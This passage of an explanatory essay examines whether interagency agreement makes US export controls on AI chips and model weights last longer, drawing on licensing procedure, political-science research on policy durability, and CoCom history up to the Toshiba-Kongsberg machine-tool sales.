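# Interagency consensus and the durability of export controls on AI chips and model weights

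## Export controls, the agencies that decide them, and what it means for one to last

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission, called a license, to send specified goods, software or technology abroad or to specified buyers. The United States applies such controls to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips from China. In January 2025 it also wrote a control on AI models, but it never enforced that control and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

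The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Department of Commerce, writes and runs the dual-use controls. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications and BIS's draft rules, and the White House often intervenes. Agreement among the four departments is known as interagency consensus. A control that all four support seems likely to outlast one that a single department pushed through, but whether it does depends a good deal on how one defines agreement and durability.

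### One shipment of chips

Suppose an American company wants to sell servers built around the H200, an Nvidia chip for AI data centers, to a firm in Shanghai. The company first looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, the BIS catalogue of controlled items. Advanced AI chips are listed under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090, mainly because of the chips' computing performance. The company then checks the destination. China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, and these chips need a license to go there. They also need one if the buyer is a German subsidiary whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

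So the company applies to BIS. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) describes the timetable. Within nine days BIS must grant the application, deny it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Each has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it sends no recommendation by then, it is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency body called the Operating Committee, and a department that loses there can appeal to more senior panels and finally to the president. All stages before the president must finish within 90 days, though the count pauses for some requests.

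BIS then approves the application, denies it or returns it without action. An approval often carries conditions on what the buyer may do with the goods, and BIS can later send someone to check that the servers are where the buyer said they would be. BIS processed 37,943 applications in 2023, about 50 percent more than in 2013, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. The division of BIS that handles licensing had 217 funded positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024.

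The outcome also depends on the reviewers' starting point. For years BIS reviewed applications to send such chips to China under a presumption of denial, so the seller needed evidence strong enough to overcome it. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the starting point to case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The H200 stayed on the control list and a company still had to apply to export it, but its chances of approval had changed.

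Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. They can be exported without a physical shipment, but US law can still cover them because it defines an export to include any "transmission" out of the country. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which also set license requirements for chips worldwide, put a BIS control on the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish them. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed that entry from the control list, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Enforcement differs for weights and chips because one leaked copy of the weights can supply any number of users, while a smuggler has to move every chip.

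### What each department wants

Commerce has the most divided job. BIS describes its mission as advancing national security, foreign policy and economic objectives together, and the law directs it to use controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy. In 1985 the Reagan administration moved export licensing out of Commerce's trade-promotion arm so that the officials promoting American exports would not also decide which goods could be exported. But BIS is still part of a department whose natural constituents are exporters.

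Defense looks at what a buyer's armed forces could do with the item. Its officials put a lot of work into license conditions, for instance on technology bound for China. But Defense also buys from the companies that want to export, and the law requires the government to deny a license that would significantly harm the US defense industrial base. State, which licenses weapons exports itself, weighs a control's effect on allies, human rights and treaty commitments. Energy runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and worries about proliferation. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* (December 2024) reported that BIS also drew on Energy's semiconductor experts when it drafted the chip rules of 2022 and 2023. These concerns don't determine how a department will vote in a given case, since Defense can favor a sale that keeps a supplier healthy and Commerce can oppose such a sale.

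The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for foreign and defense policy, and its staff work in the White House under the National Security Adviser. The staff have no vote on licenses, but they have influence earlier, when rules are being made. BIS officials told GAO that information they received from the NSC in January 2022 helped to start the first chip rule, which they began to develop that spring. Commerce drafted the rule, and other departments reviewed it. In November 2026, by contrast, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to chips that it described as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the NSC. The announcement did not mention State, Defense or Energy. The case shows that BIS's publication of a rule reveals little about who wanted it, though the omission is not evidence that those departments objected.

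### The law underneath

Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime export-control law in 1949, and later replaced it with the Export Administration Acts of 1969 and 1979. These laws had expiry dates, and from the 1970s on Congress repeatedly let them lapse before renewing them. Each time, the president kept the controls in force under emergency powers. The longest gap began in 1994. For nearly 24 years, except for ten months in 2000 and 2001 when Congress revived the 1979 Act, the dual-use system depended on declarations of national emergency and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law meant for crises.

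The controls stayed in force throughout. Exporters kept applying for licenses, and BIS continued to issue rules. A control can therefore outlast the statute that created it, as long as successive presidents want it to.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president a lasting power to control exports, with no expiry date. Under its transition provisions in the U.S. Code, rules made under the old law and the emergency powers stayed in force until someone modified or revoked them. The Act leaves the executive branch to decide which chips need a license. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50* (2021), the Secretary of Commerce keeps the control list and sets license requirements "in consultation with" State, Defense and Energy. This is a weak requirement, because a Secretary who hears objections from all three and goes ahead anyway has arguably complied.

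The Act also makes the contents of the controls easy to change. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed regulation, take public comment and defend the result in court if someone sues. A later section of *Title 50* of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from those general requirements, though the president must tell two congressional committees about amendments in advance. BIS has often used interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. It told GAO that it issued the chip rules this way partly to keep buyers from stockpiling.

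### How easily each instrument comes undone

The government can impose or lift a control through several kinds of legal instrument, and they differ greatly in how much it takes to reverse them. From hardest to easiest:

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What that takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president or over a veto | A bill through both houses | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 |
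| Regulation | BIS, for the Secretary of Commerce | Consultation, advance notice to Congress, a new published rule | January 2026 rule on the H200 |
| Executive order | The president | A new order | 1995 order on license disputes |
| Letter to one company | BIS | Another letter, possibly private | October 2023 notice to Nvidia |
| Announcement of non-enforcement | Commerce's leadership | Another announcement | May 2025 press release on the AI Diffusion Rule |

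The middle of this ranking is debatable. An executive order outranks a regulation in that no department can change it, but it is more fragile because a president can revoke it quickly without consulting anyone. The 1995 order matters here because it contains the procedure for settling license disputes. Congress endorsed that procedure in the 2018 Act, but only as a nonbinding "sense of Congress". A president could therefore change much of the departments' say over licenses by signing a new order.

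The 2018 Act allows BIS to notify a single company that it needs a license for some export. The law firm Miller & Chevalier describes these "is informed" letters as private notices from a BIS official about, for example, an unacceptable risk that goods will be diverted; the notice itself creates the license requirement. BIS can therefore act quickly. In October 2023 it published chip rules that were to take effect on 17 November, then told Nvidia that the license requirements applied to it immediately, as Export Compliance Daily reported in *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). BIS can presumably withdraw such a requirement just as quickly, with few outsiders in a position to notice.

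An announcement of non-enforcement is the oddest of the five because it leaves the law unchanged. Commerce said in a press release on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to begin complying, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. A year later GAO, in its decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that this policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's view has little practical force because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything, as Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) point out in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. Still, the press release gave companies very little to rely on, since until BIS repealed the rule, a new Secretary could have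 begun to enforce it with another press release.

### Three strengths of agreement

"The agencies agreed" can mean at least three things. Under unanimity, all four departments actively support a decision. Under a majority, more departments support it than oppose it, and those opposed must accept the result. Under a no-objection standard, no department opposes it, but some may have said nothing. The license process uses the two weaker standards. Senior panels decide appeals by majority, and the 30-day rule treats a department's silence as consent.

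The difference plausibly affects how long a control lasts. A department that lost a vote has a reason to reopen the question when the White House changes hands. One that let a deadline pass has no particular reason to defend the outcome when a company lobbies against it. These are guesses about motive, and the formal record is a poor guide to what departments thought. Reviewing officials told GAO that they had sometimes recommended denying a license just to start the dispute process, which let them see all the information about the application, so a recorded objection may be a request for documents. Silence can also mislead. Energy officials said they did not always know that a BIS background report on a foreign buyer existed.

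### What it means for a control to last

A control is durable if it keeps its scope and effect under pressure. Its scope is the items, buyers and destinations it covers, and its effect is whether it stops, or at least conditions, the transfers it targets. The pressure comes from three directions, and each is a separate test of durability.

An export control has to survive three tests to last. The first is a change of administration, when the new president's team may drop the control or keep it in name only. The second is lobbying by the companies that lose sales and sometimes by their customers' governments. The third is evasion. Buyers may smuggle the chips, use a subsidiary to hide who is buying, or rent computing power in a data center outside China so that no chip enters the country. Passing one test is weak evidence that a control will pass the others. Three presidents in a row might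 keep a control that buyers widely evade, for example, and a new president might end one that is well enforced.

A control's effect is harder to observe than its legal status, since a control can stay on the books after it has stopped doing anything. The clearest example is the AI Diffusion Rule, which remained legally in force in the Code of Federal Regulations for about eighteen months after the press release, even though, in GAO's words, its rights and obligations "no longer function in practice". The government did not formally rescind it until BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

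Weakening can be much less visible than that. Defense officials gave GAO seven licenses from which, they said, BIS had removed conditions the Operating Committee had already agreed to. They found out by accident while searching old licenses for precedents. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five of the seven. It said some repeated promises the exporter had already made, and the rest concerned items or uses that were not part of the transaction. If so, little was lost in those cases. But BIS made that judgment without asking the departments that had wanted the conditions, and an agreement that one party can change afterwards is weaker than it looks in the minutes.

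Sometimes a control also appears to have lapsed when it is still in force. Since November 2023, BIS had required a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they operated. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations. When Commerce stopped enforcing the rule, exporters could not tell whether the older requirement still applied. More than a year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS said in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied all along.

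## What political science predicts about which policies last

Most research on how long policies last concerns agencies, spending programs and presidential orders, so it applies to export controls only by analogy. The theories behind it still imply fairly clearly that whether agreement among departments should make a control last depends on whether "agreement" means a shared opinion or a right to block changes, since the two can have opposite effects.

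### Policy as a bargain

*Bureaucratic Politics* (Allison and Halperin, 1972) explains what a government does as the outcome of bargaining among officials who hold different posts, care about different things and have unequal power. The outcome may be something none of them wanted. The paper opens with the Tet holiday of 1968, when North Vietnamese troops attacked a large number of South Vietnamese cities. The natural way to explain the attacks is to treat North Vietnam as a single person and look for a purpose that would make them sensible. Allison and Halperin propose looking inside the government instead.

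An export rule fits this pattern. Defense might ask for a low performance threshold and Commerce for a high one, and the regulation ends up with a number that neither would have chosen alone. That number reflects how much power each agency had when they settled, and officials who arrive after an election have no stake in the compromise.

One weakness of the theory is that the president chooses most of the bargainers. The president can fire any of the four secretaries, and a president who cares about an issue can decide whose advice counts. Bargaining among departments may therefore mostly explain what happens on issues the president isn't paying attention to.

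### Tying the next administration's hands

Officials who expect to lose power have a reason to build institutions that their opponents will find hard to dismantle. The political scientist Terry Moe developed this idea in essays of 1989 and 1990. Wikisum's notes on the 1990 essay highlight two problems, political uncertainty and compromise. A winning coalition knows that its opponents may later control the agency it creates, so it shields the agency from outside control, even if the agency works less well as a result. It also has to compromise with the losers, who ask for features that will hobble the agency. According to Wikisum's notes on the 1989 essay, Moe wrote that American public bureaucracy "is not designed to be effective."

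The departments' right to review license applications looks like a structure of this kind. It gives Defense a say in decisions that a trade-minded Commerce secretary would otherwise make alone, but it also gives Commerce a forum in which to outvote Defense.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in 1987 that procedure can serve the same purpose as structure. Legislators cannot watch every decision an agency makes, but they can require it to give notice, take comments and justify itself. These requirements warn the groups legislators care about in time for them to complain. In a later paper, *Political Origins of APA*, the three applied the idea to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the general law on how agencies make rules. They concluded that the Act was the first step toward a body of law that biases policy toward the status quo.

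The evidence that Congress can use procedures to control agencies is mixed. In *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, Balla studied the comment process for an overhaul of what Medicare, the public health insurance program, pays physicians. The agency responded more to physicians who expected their fees to fall than to the reform's intended beneficiaries, the opposite of what we would expect if Congress had stacked the process in the beneficiaries' favor.

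Export controls are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, so the question is partly moot for them, and interagency review is the main procedural check that remains.

### Who can block a change

*Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995) offers the most exact of these theories. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change policy. The "winset" of the status quo is the set of alternatives that could defeat it. When the winset is small, few proposals can pass and those that do are modest; when it is empty, policy cannot change. Tsebelis shows that neither adding a veto player nor moving the players further apart along a line ever enlarges the winset. A body whose own members disagree widely tends to leave more room for change.

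Suppose chip rules differ only in strictness, from 0 (no control) to 10 (a total ban). Commerce wants 3, State 5, Energy 6 and Defense 8, and each prefers whichever option is closer to its own number. The current rule is 6. A new administration then lowers every preference by 2, so Commerce wants 1, State 3, Energy 4 and Defense 6.

| Who must agree to a change | Under the old preferences | Under the new preferences |
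|---|---|---|
| All four departments | Rule stays at 6 | Rule stays at 6 |
| Any three of the four | Rule stays at 6 | Rule falls to somewhere between 2 and 6 |
| Commerce alone | Rule falls to 3 | Rule falls to 1 |

If decisions must be unanimous, the rule stays at 6, because Defense now wants exactly 6 and will refuse anything else. If three votes are enough, Commerce, State and Energy can override Defense, but they can't move the rule below 2, because Energy wants 4 and would rather keep 6 than go lower than 2. If Commerce could decide alone, it would move the rule to 1, though with that much power it would never have left the rule at 6.

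The unanimity requirement only just protects the rule here. If the new administration had moved preferences by 3 instead of 2, Defense would want 5, and all four departments would vote to relax the rule.

If all four departments had agreed from the start and wanted 6, the same shift would take all of them to 4, and they would relax the rule unanimously as soon as they met. The rule survived in the first version because Defense had wanted a much stricter rule than the others did. A right to block protects a control even after most departments have changed their minds, which consensus alone does not do.

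The right to block protects lax rules just as well, and for a new technology the status quo is often no control at all. Suppose the agencies have their original preferences and the rule in force is 3. State, Energy and Defense all want something stricter, and if three votes were enough, they could raise it to almost 7. Under unanimity, Commerce keeps it at 3 indefinitely. Tsebelis takes no position on whether stability is good, because people who like the status quo will want it and people who dislike it won't.

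A voting rule doesn't constrain a president who can dictate every vote. If four departments must each consent but the president decides how all four vote, there is only one veto player, and policy follows that person's preference until someone else takes over and changes it again. So before counting votes in any real dispute, one has to ask whether the departments were free to choose them. The actual license process, which uses majority votes, falls well short of the table's top row.

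### How long agencies, programs and orders have lasted

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, tested the old belief that government agencies never end. He found that 251 of 426 federal agencies created in the United States between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. He gives this as 62 percent, but it is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman had found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so he missed every agency created and abolished in between.

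Lewis then estimated what affects an agency's hazard rate, the chance that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then. The hazard was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, enough to raise a 3 percent chance of ending to about 5 percent. It more than tripled when one party took control of both the White House and Congress from the other. Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those the executive created on its own. War raised the hazard roughly two and a half times, because presidents reorganize the government to fight.

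Lewis counted organizations, and the work of a terminated agency often continues. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the remaining functions to a new board in the Department of Transportation. With the AI Diffusion Rule, the policy stopped operating while BIS carried on. Lewis's numbers are therefore better evidence about the durability of the agencies that run export controls than about the durability of any particular control. He also concluded, contrary to Moe's theory, that if new majorities can terminate agencies this often, designing an agency to withstand them protects it less than its designers hope.

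Studies of other countries reach similar conclusions. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers ended agencies their predecessors had created, whether or not those agencies were meeting their targets. *Agency Problems and the Politics of Administrative Reorganization* traces every Swedish executive agency between 1960 and 2014 and argues that governments often reorganize agencies to undo the insulation earlier governments gave them.

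Berry, Burden and Howell (2010) tracked federal domestic programs that Congress had set up since 1971, rather than agencies. Programs were more vulnerable when the party balance in Congress had shifted since they were enacted. This fits Lewis's result about presidents, and both studies suggest that policies are less secure once their supporters lose power.

Executive orders are closer to export rules, because a president can undo either without Congress. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the orders that presidents issued and revoked between 1937 and 2013. According to Knowt's study notes on the article, presidents revoked a quarter of them, and the risk of revocation was about 20 percent lower for orders issued when the president's opponents held Congress, 30 percent lower for orders that rested on recent statutory authority and 24 percent lower for orders on foreign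 policy. Thrower attributes the lower risk under an opposing Congress to presidents writing more moderate orders, which their successors mind less. If the same holds for export rules, a control issued under the 2018 Act should last longer than one issued under emergency powers, and a compromise should last longer than a rule that gives one side everything it wanted.

That explanation may not be solid. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, rechecked the data and found, among other errors, 65 orders whose revocation was credited to the wrong president. After they corrected the errors, the estimates for divided government changed direction depending on which control variables they included. Disagreement between the president who issued an order and the later one held up best as a predictor of revocation. They also found that one 1986 order by Ronald Reagan accounted for about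 23 percent of all revocations, and nearly everything it revoked was obsolete. The data show much more clearly that an order's survival depends on who is president than that compromise makes it last.

Lowande and Poznansky also found that orders whose consequences are hard to reverse, such as transfers of land, were less likely to be revoked. They classified orders that continued export control regulations as easily reversed. That seems right for a control, which stops having an effect the day it ends, but wrong for a decision to allow exports. A president can restore a ban but cannot recall the servers already running in Shanghai, and leaked model weights are even harder to recall. Even if strict and lax rules were revoked equally often, the lax periods would have more lasting effects.

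Nobody has settled whether consulting more agencies makes a policy last longer. Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* lists this as a question for future research when discussing Andrew Rudalevige's archival study of how the White House drafts orders. Rudalevige suspected that longer deliberation among agencies helps an order last, and he found preliminary evidence for it. This is the closest that research on executive orders comes to the claim that interagency consensus makes export controls more durable.

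Consultation may also shape a control's original text more than it prevents repeal. Thrower's manuscript *Between Two Fires* reports that half of all orders issued between 1949 and 2013 were later altered, 31 percent by outright revocation. She argues that a large rewrite needs time and agreement across agencies, while revocation is a simple decision to reject the whole order. A control that four departments took months to draft might therefore be revoked by a single decision.

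### Delay and weak compromises

A common complaint about consensus is that it produces rules that come late and do little. The strictness scale shows why those rules can be weak. With no control in place and the original preferences of 3, 5, 6 and 8, all four departments want some control, so they will get one even under unanimity. But Commerce, at 3, is as far from 6 as from 0, so it has no reason to accept a rule of 6 and will refuse anything stricter. If Commerce also writes the first draft, it can propose 3, and the others will accept that over nothing.

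Requiring a department's consent also causes delay, because the department can withhold it for a while. Rudalevige found that some executive orders take far longer than others and some are never issued. A delay of a few months matters little for most policies, but with chip controls it gives buyers time to stockpile.

A weak rule may still be worth having if it lasts. Under the new, laxer preferences of 1, 3, 4 and 6, a rule of 3 survives even when three votes are enough to change it, because only Commerce wants less. The rule of 6 would not have survived. Thrower makes a similar argument about moderate orders, and the doubts about her data apply here too.

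*Veto Players and Policy Trade-Offs* disputes the usual assumption that a government must choose between committing to a policy and adapting it. People who expect to bargain with each other for years can adjust a rule without renegotiating the whole agreement. That is plausible for career officials in BIS and the Pentagon who meet every week, but less so for political appointees who leave within a few years.

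Neither reply fully answers the complaint. A rule of 3 that lasts is worth very little if it lets through the chips that matter. A performance threshold that nobody can revise also goes out of date quickly, because the industry keeps releasing new chips. So the case for consensus is strongest where the departments already want roughly the same thing or can update the threshold without a new dispute each time.

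### Other reasons a control might last

Even if all four departments support a control and it lasts for twenty years, their agreement may not have helped it last.

A shared perception of threat may explain both why departments agree on a control and why it lasts. If they all fear the same foreign weapons program, for example, that fear could produce the agreement and also keep the control in place. Researchers can test this by looking at what happens when the fear fades but the committees and voting rules remain. If the control ends anyway, the committees were not sustaining it.

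Foreign availability could also decide whether a control lasts. Once buyers can get a comparable product from another country, a control costs American firms sales without denying the buyer much, and even its defenders may give up on it. If a control collapses soon after a foreign rival reaches the market, the rival probably caused the collapse. Technology can also make a control irrelevant without any political decision. *How long do policy changes matter?*, a study of referendums, estimates that a policy's half-life is about 50 years, which is longer than any chip threshold will stay relevant, and suggests that obsolescence may matter more to a policy's effects than political reversal.

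Companies that lose sales to export controls have a strong reason to lobby against them, while the public that the controls protect hardly notices them. The same referendum study found that policies which attracted more interest after the vote persisted less. This suggests that controls on AI chips, a market that has grown enormously since 2022, will weaken as lost sales grow, whatever the departments think. But industry may also come to support a control. *Persistent Unilateral Action* presents a formal model in which a president's order can start a feedback loop that softens opposition to it, so whether the order lasts depends on the power of interest groups. A chip control could start such a loop if American cloud companies came to favor it because it left them with fewer Chinese competitors for scarce chips.

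Presidential interest is the hardest factor to separate from agreement among departments, because a president can get them to agree. Once the White House has announced a policy, support from four departments doesn't count as four independent pieces of evidence. The departments' recommendations from before the announcement would be much better evidence, but those records are often secret. Without them, the most useful comparisons are between controls that a president took up personally and controls that the same president left to the departments.

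## CoCom, 1949 to 1994: unanimity among allies and disputes in Washington

For more than four decades, the United States and its allies restricted trade with the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a committee in Paris whose decisions required every member's agreement. CoCom is a long test of whether agreement makes an export control last, although its parties were governments rather than departments. American departments also had to agree on a position before the US delegate could give an answer in Paris, and that often took them a long time.

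### A committee without a treaty

CoCom grew out of talks among the United States, Britain and France, and began work on 1 January 1950. By 1953 it had fifteen members, including Japan and most of NATO. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), Congress's Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the founders had ever put their agreement in writing. CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone, so each government enforced the rules through its own laws, customs officers and police. Secrecy suited several governments. West German officials thought CoCom would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

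CoCom kept three lists, covering weapons, nuclear materials, and dual-use industrial items such as jet engines and computers. Members argued mainly about the industrial list. They needed the whole committee's permission to sell the most sensitive items on it to communist countries. They could sell others up to a set quantity, and the rest if they monitored how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

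If a French company in the 1970s wanted to sell Moscow an embargoed computer and the French government was willing, the government sent an "exception request" to CoCom in Paris, where delegates met every week. The other governments had 18 days to answer, with an automatic two-week extension if they had not decided. One objection defeated the request. France could still go ahead by declaring that its national interest required the sale, because no CoCom decision was binding. Governments did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often they kept an awkward case away from the committee by deciding that they did not need to submit it or by settling it privately with other governments.

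Unanimity favored control because the embargo was the default and any one member could preserve it. But a veto worked only if the member it overruled complied. In 1976 the Cyril Bath Company, an American toolmaker, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. Washington refused, then relented because similar presses were available from France. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) reports that investigators found the French had exported theirs without asking CoCom. The committee still rejected the American request because France would not admit to having supplied comparable machines, so Cyril Bath lost the sale even though the Soviet Union got presses from France.

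### What moved the lists

CoCom never published its lists, so Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre estimated the length of the embargo list from national lists and private interviews. The Office of Technology Assessment reproduced their figures.

| Date | Estimated items under embargo | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | Founding |
| January 1952 | 285 | Korean War |
| August 1954 | 170 | A year after the Korean armistice |
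| July 1958 | 118 | After a general review of the list |
| September 1969 | 156 | Growing trade with Eastern Europe |
| March 1976 | 149 | Détente, the easing of relations with Moscow |

The voting rule stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain why the list more than tripled in just over two years and then shrank by more than half. The Korean War explains the growth much better, and the end of the war and European pressure for trade explain much of the shrinkage. The number of entries is a crude measure because an entry can be broad or narrow, but changes this large probably reflect real changes in the scope of the controls.

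American aid gave CoCom's members a reason to cooperate at the start. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, more than three times the value of Western Europe's trade with the East. The Battle Act of 1951 threatened to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods. Washington never carried out the threat, and by 1955 trade with the East was worth more than the aid. CoCom lasted until 1994, so its members must have had some other reason to stay.

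Unanimity also limited the controls Washington could get through CoCom. In November 1962 Washington wanted to stop sales of large steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline, but it knew that Britain would refuse in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO. West Germany forced its companies to cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain, Italy and Japan remained free to sell similar pipe. The embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and prompted the Soviet Union to expand its own pipemaking.

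The length of the list is a misleading measure of durability. It barely changed from the mid-1960s, but the value of the exceptions that members approved rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977, in current dollars. In 1977 members rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests, and the United States had objected to 30 of those 31. It also filed about two-fifths of the requests, and the committee rejected no American request from 1974 to 1977. There was an innocent explanation, since American companies had a large lead in computers, the item that members most often wanted to sell, but the allies still thought it hypocritical.

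CIA analysts attributed the loosening of controls up to 1979 to growing Soviet capability, the allies' wish to trade during détente and the spread of suppliers outside CoCom. Under these pressures, the unanimity rule was more effective at preserving the formal embargo than at stopping goods from moving.

### Slow answers from Washington

When another country's exception request reached Washington, it went to a working group from State, Defense, Commerce, Energy and the Treasury, with the CIA advising. The group worked by consensus, and if it failed to agree, the case went up to deputy assistant secretaries and then to assistant secretaries. This could easily take longer than CoCom's 18-day deadline. GAO examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States delayed more of them, and for longer, than other members did. US delegates often could not tell the allies why, and some American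 officials did not know that the deadlines existed.

Some allied officials and businessmen suspected that Washington was delaying their sales to help American competitors. By 1979 more of them blamed the delays on the procedure instead.

The political scientist Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, *Economic Containment* (1992), centers on American leadership. Roughly, he argued that the allies cooperated best when the United States limited the embargo to goods of real military value and followed the same rules itself, and that divisions inside the US government made this kind of leadership harder. Officials who disagreed about the embargo's purpose had trouble persuading foreign governments to bear its costs.

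The delays fit Mastanduno's argument, and so does the confusion over a computer for the Soviet news agency TASS. President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a license to sell it in July 1978, then reversed the decision in April 1979. A French firm ended up with the contract. But the argument accounts better for CoCom's effectiveness than for its survival, since the committee outlived decades of quarrels in Washington.

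### Know-how instead of products

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually known as the Bucy report, concluded that the government was controlling the wrong things. It was written by a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group, and chaired by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The task force, whose experts came mostly from industry, studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, which include computer chips.

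Bucy's group argued that a country gains more from learning to design and manufacture jet engines than from buying one, because it can then build as many as it likes and improve them. They thought that taking a finished product apart rarely reveals how to make it. In their ranking of 17 ways to transfer technology, buyers learned more when sellers taught more actively. Complete factories and licenses that include extensive teaching were near the top, and trade exhibits were at the bottom.

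The government should concentrate its export controls on detailed manufacturing instructions, products that come with extensive technical training, and "keystone" equipment, meaning the special machine that completes a production line. Buyers' promises about how they would use these were no protection. A government cannot take back know-how once it has released it, and AI model weights pose the same problem.

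Bucy's group also distinguished between two kinds of American lead. If both countries were improving the same technology step by step, the group expected the gap to narrow whatever the government did, and it advised officials to compare what the buyer would gain now with what it would soon learn by itself. If the United States had jumped to a new method, the group advised them to refuse to release the key elements at all.

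In return, Bucy's group wanted officials to approve most product sales quickly and to "shorten drastically" the CoCom list. It also wanted Defense to lead in setting policy and Washington to stop sharing critical know-how with any ally that leaked it. Freer product sales suited the manufacturers on the panel, though this does not make the group's reasoning wrong.

European officials replied that their laws let them control equipment but not knowledge, and that nobody could separate a technology from the product in practice. In the United States, the control lists were never shortened in the way Bucy's group had hoped. Defense compiled an 800-page Militarily Critical Technologies List, which, according to Wrubel, included items on neither CoCom's list nor Commerce's. In the late 1980s, only 124 of the 214 categories on Commerce's list matched CoCom's, so American companies needed permission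 for many sales that their foreign competitors could make freely.

### The fight over license reviews

The Export Administration Act of 1979 put Commerce in charge of dual-use licenses but let the Secretary of Defense review applications for exports to countries subject to national security controls. President Reagan came to office wanting tighter controls, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) described a package that included stronger export controls, an expanded list of critical technologies and more effort against industrial espionage. By 1986 Defense was also reviewing some exports to non-communist countries, from which goods could reach the Soviet bloc. Commerce had the most trade to lose in sales to these countries.

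The dispute peaked in 1987. In January Reagan announced a "Competitiveness Initiative" that included making American controls less restrictive relative to those of Europe and Japan (Bown 2023). A National Academy of Sciences panel then made similar recommendations. It reported that foreign customers were looking for other suppliers, partly because they no longer thought the United States reliable after it had tried to block sales of gas and oil equipment over its allies' opposition. But the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* also gave the Pentagon's side from the panel's report. Defense Department studies estimated that uncontrolled Western technology saved the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year, and that the United States would have to spend $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion to match the resulting gains.

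Richard Perle, who had led the campaign for stricter controls as an assistant secretary of defense, dismissed competitiveness as "this year's slogan masquerading as a policy" in remarks that Multinational Monitor (1987) printed. He accused Congress and the Commerce Department of trying to weaken the controls, and the administration of giving in.

Four years later, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) found that the departments still had weak procedures for resolving such disputes promptly, which had made their conflicts worse. Departments interpreted the licensing rules differently because they had no clear guidelines and no one above them consistently set policy.

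The panel proposed that the president set export control policy in a national security directive and that a committee under the national security adviser or a deputy settle exceptional disputes. One agency would run all licensing. The panel thought State poorly suited to detailed licensing work and Defense too little inclined to weigh commercial interests. It chose Commerce, though it admitted that a department meant to promote business might favor looser controls. In 1995 President Clinton instead set up a formal appeals process with successive levels, which let the other departments contest a license.

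### Eight milling machines

While Washington argued over who should review licenses, the Soviet Union was using false paperwork to buy some of the equipment it wanted. In 1980 a Soviet trade organization began looking in the West for machines that could cut quieter submarine propellers. John Walker, an American spying for Moscow, had revealed that the US Navy could track Soviet submarines by their propeller noise. The Soviets approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, which approached Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Toshiba Corporation. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computers that guided the machines.

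Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four milling machines in 1981 for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 220 tonnes and could cut along nine axes at once, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). CoCom prohibited sales to the Soviet bloc of machine tools with three or more independent axes, so Toshiba Machine told Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) that it was exporting a two-axis model for civilian use in Leningrad. Kongsberg, which supplied the computers for the machines, told its government that they were for less capable machines. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold four more machines, with five axes, disguised as drilling machines.

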